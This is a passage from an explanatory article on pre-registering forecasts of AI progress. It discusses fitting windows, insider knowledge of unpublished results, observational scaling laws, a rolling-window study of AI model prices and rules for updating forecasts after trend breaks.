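This finding is more useful to forecasters than the one from the heart trials because it concerns what a registration contains. An economist who registers a trial without an analysis plan can still choose how to analyse the data, just as a forecaster who registers only a series and a target date can still choose among the 96 fits. The size of the effect may again be different for growth forecasts, which usually have no significance threshold to reach.

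### The data the author has already seen

Someone who registers a 2024 start date in December 2026 already knows that growth sped up after 2024. Registration stops them from changing the date later, but it does not make the fit to past data better evidence for the forecast. Only models released after registration can test the forecast fairly.

Such a test can take a long time. If METR's horizons are accurate to within a factor of two, the halfway-point rule used in the examples requires two forecasts to differ by a factor of four before one reading is enough to choose between them. Starting from the same horizon, doubling times of 89 and 131 days produce that gap after 18 months. For training compute, growth rates of 4.2x and 5x a year would take more than 12 years to differ by a factor of 9. Using several models with independent errors would shorten the wait, but registering a choice between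 two such similar rates has little practical use.

Insiders who have seen unpublished results, such as the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models, could present them as forecasts. A registration should therefore state which unpublished results its author has seen. In the index example, models released between 1 September and 1 December 2026 are also a problem, because the forecaster knows their scores even though the fit leaves them out. If one of them still holds the record in June 2028, the result is not an entirely clean test of the forecast.

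### Predictions fixed in advance for AI models

An early AI example concerns how skills relate to each other, not growth over time. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected standard benchmark results for 77 language models from 21 families. They reduced each model's scores to a few general measures of ability, the first three of which captured about 97% of the variation, and fitted S-curves that predicted performance on harder tasks from those measures. They registered the fitted curves and promised to report how well the curves predicted the performance of future models.

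The method did well on models that already existed. Curves fitted to models weaker than GPT-3.5 closely predicted how GPT-4 would perform on tasks that require a series of actions. GPT-4 was held out of the fit, but the researchers could have known its results when they designed the method. They published updated results in September 2024, about four months after the first version. This was too soon to show whether the curves would still predict well after a change in training methods, since OpenAI released the first reasoning models that same month.

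Ruan and colleagues did not need a start date either, because their curves contain no dates. They instead had to choose which weaker models to include. Predicting when AI will reach a given score on the harder tasks still requires a forecast of how fast the general measures will rise, and that forecast needs a fitting window.

More recent forecasts have been only partly fixed in advance. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues published an extrapolation in which the best models would gain 0.55 units a year on their index, or about 1.65 units by October 2028. They gave the window, the rate and the date but no scoring rule, and called the extrapolation naive. Because the index now uses a different scale, whoever checks the forecast in 2028 will have to choose a conversion as well as a scoring rule.

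*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) includes a "time capsule" of AI models' forecasts of results after April 2026. It fixes the predictions in advance, but not the data used to make them. Nearly all the forecasts for GPQA Diamond, a science test, and MMMLU, a multilingual exam, were close to the maximum score. This leaves so little room for error that they will be of little use for comparing forecasters. The models disagreed much more about Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of questions, especially when the test allowed tools.

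### A rule that chose seven months

A window chosen by a rule can still be poor, as a study of AI prices shows. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated how fast prices fall for AI models of a given capability. It related the logarithm of price to capability and month within a rolling window and kept only the price change between the window's last two months. It then moved the window forward a month at a time, repeating the calculation, and joined the monthly changes into an index.

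Zhu registered the analysis after collecting the price data but before estimating anything. The study measured prices per token (the small unit of text that companies bill for) and per completed task. These can diverge because reasoning models use more tokens for each task. Zhu stated in advance that the comparison would use the longest window in which the two series had at least 12 points in common, which was seven months. The table gives the annual price changes from the first version, dated September 2026.

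| Rolling window | Price per token | Price per task |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | −40% | +63% |
| 13 months | −52% | −60% |

With the seven-month window, the price per completed task rose while the price per token fell. With the 13-month window, both fell, and the price per task fell faster. The 13-month result is also weak evidence, and was rightly rejected under the rule, because its per-task series has only five monthly changes, from March to August 2026, while its per-token series goes back to January 2025.

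The rule prevented Zhu from picking seven months to suit the result, but there was still too little data. One method of calculating the uncertainty in the gap between the two rates gave an interval that just excluded zero, but the intervals from two other methods included it. In a November revision, Zhu withdrew the per-task result because every per-task interval now included zero.

The revision also overrode a rule by ending the data in July 2026 instead of August. This reduced the annual fall in the price per token since January 2025 from 52% to 40%. The price had fallen by about a third in August alone, although the median price change among models priced in both July and August was zero.

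A change in data collection probably caused the fall in August. Zhu had taken earlier prices from archived web pages and August's from live ones, and only 9 of the 242 listings in August matched a listing in July. Under a rule fixed before Zhu inspected the August data, the decision to keep the month depended on how much of the fall came from newly observed models. That share was only 12%, so August qualified to stay. But the rule did not cover a change of source, and Zhu dropped the month anyway.

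Dropping August was probably right, but Zhu made the decision after seeing its effect. Readers can judge it because the paper reports what the rule required, both rates and the reason for the change. Following the rule without exception would have meant keeping a fall in prices that was probably an artefact. A registration should therefore allow exceptions, as long as the author labels them and publishes the result under the original rule.

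The window length still affects the results in the revised data. Prices per token fell by 27% a year with a seven-month window and by 39% with a 13-month window, but rose by 6% with a 25-month window. These series cover different periods because a longer window needs more months of data before its first result, and the 25-month series begins only in January 2026. A forecaster who registers a window length should also check how many usable results it will leave.

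### Updating the window by rule

A fixed window could commit a forecaster to an old growth rate after the trend has changed. A registration can avoid this by fixing a rule for moving the window instead of a permanent start date. Zhu used a rolling window for this reason. In the first version, the estimated price premium for extra capability fell from 0.79 to 0.45 between the first and last 13-month windows, a change that a single fit to all the data would have hidden.

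The next table shows how quickly two kinds of window respond to a change in growth. It uses the earlier formula for the slope of a window that spans a change, assuming evenly spaced readings. Each entry shows how far the fitted slope has moved from the old growth rate toward the new one.

| Time since the change | Two-year rolling window | Fixed start, eight years before the change |
|---|---|---|
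| 6 months | 16% | 1% |
| 1 year | 50% | 3% |
| 18 months | 84% | 7% |
| 2 years | 100% | 10% |

The rolling window adapts much faster, at the usual cost of a noisier slope. Adding a test for a breakpoint lets the forecaster discard old data sooner when a change is clear. For the index example, the full updating rule could be:

1. On 1 January and 1 July, add any new record-setting models and search for one breakpoint since September 2024, leaving at least four records on each side.
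2. If the test finds a change, fit the line only to records after the breakpoint. Otherwise, use the records from the last two years.
3. Publish the new forecast for 30 June 2028 beside the earlier ones, and score all of them.

There are three update dates before the forecast is due. Testing at the usual 5% level on each date could give a false alarm in up to 14% of series without a change. The forecaster should therefore simulate the whole sequence of tests and set a critical value that keeps the overall rate at 5%.

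Scoring every version matters because a forecaster who updates until shortly before the scoring date will almost always end up close to the result. The December 2026 forecast tests whether the trend could be projected 19 months ahead, while the January 2028 update tests only a six-month projection.

No updating rule can anticipate a change. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that extrapolation assumes continuity and can't predict breakthroughs or plateaus. The rule above requires at least four records after a breakpoint, so it would take about seven months to detect a change at the recent pace of releases, and longer if progress slowed and records became rarer. A forecaster worried about a plateau could add a separate trigger, such as nine months without a new record, and register in advance what the forecast will be if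 that happens.
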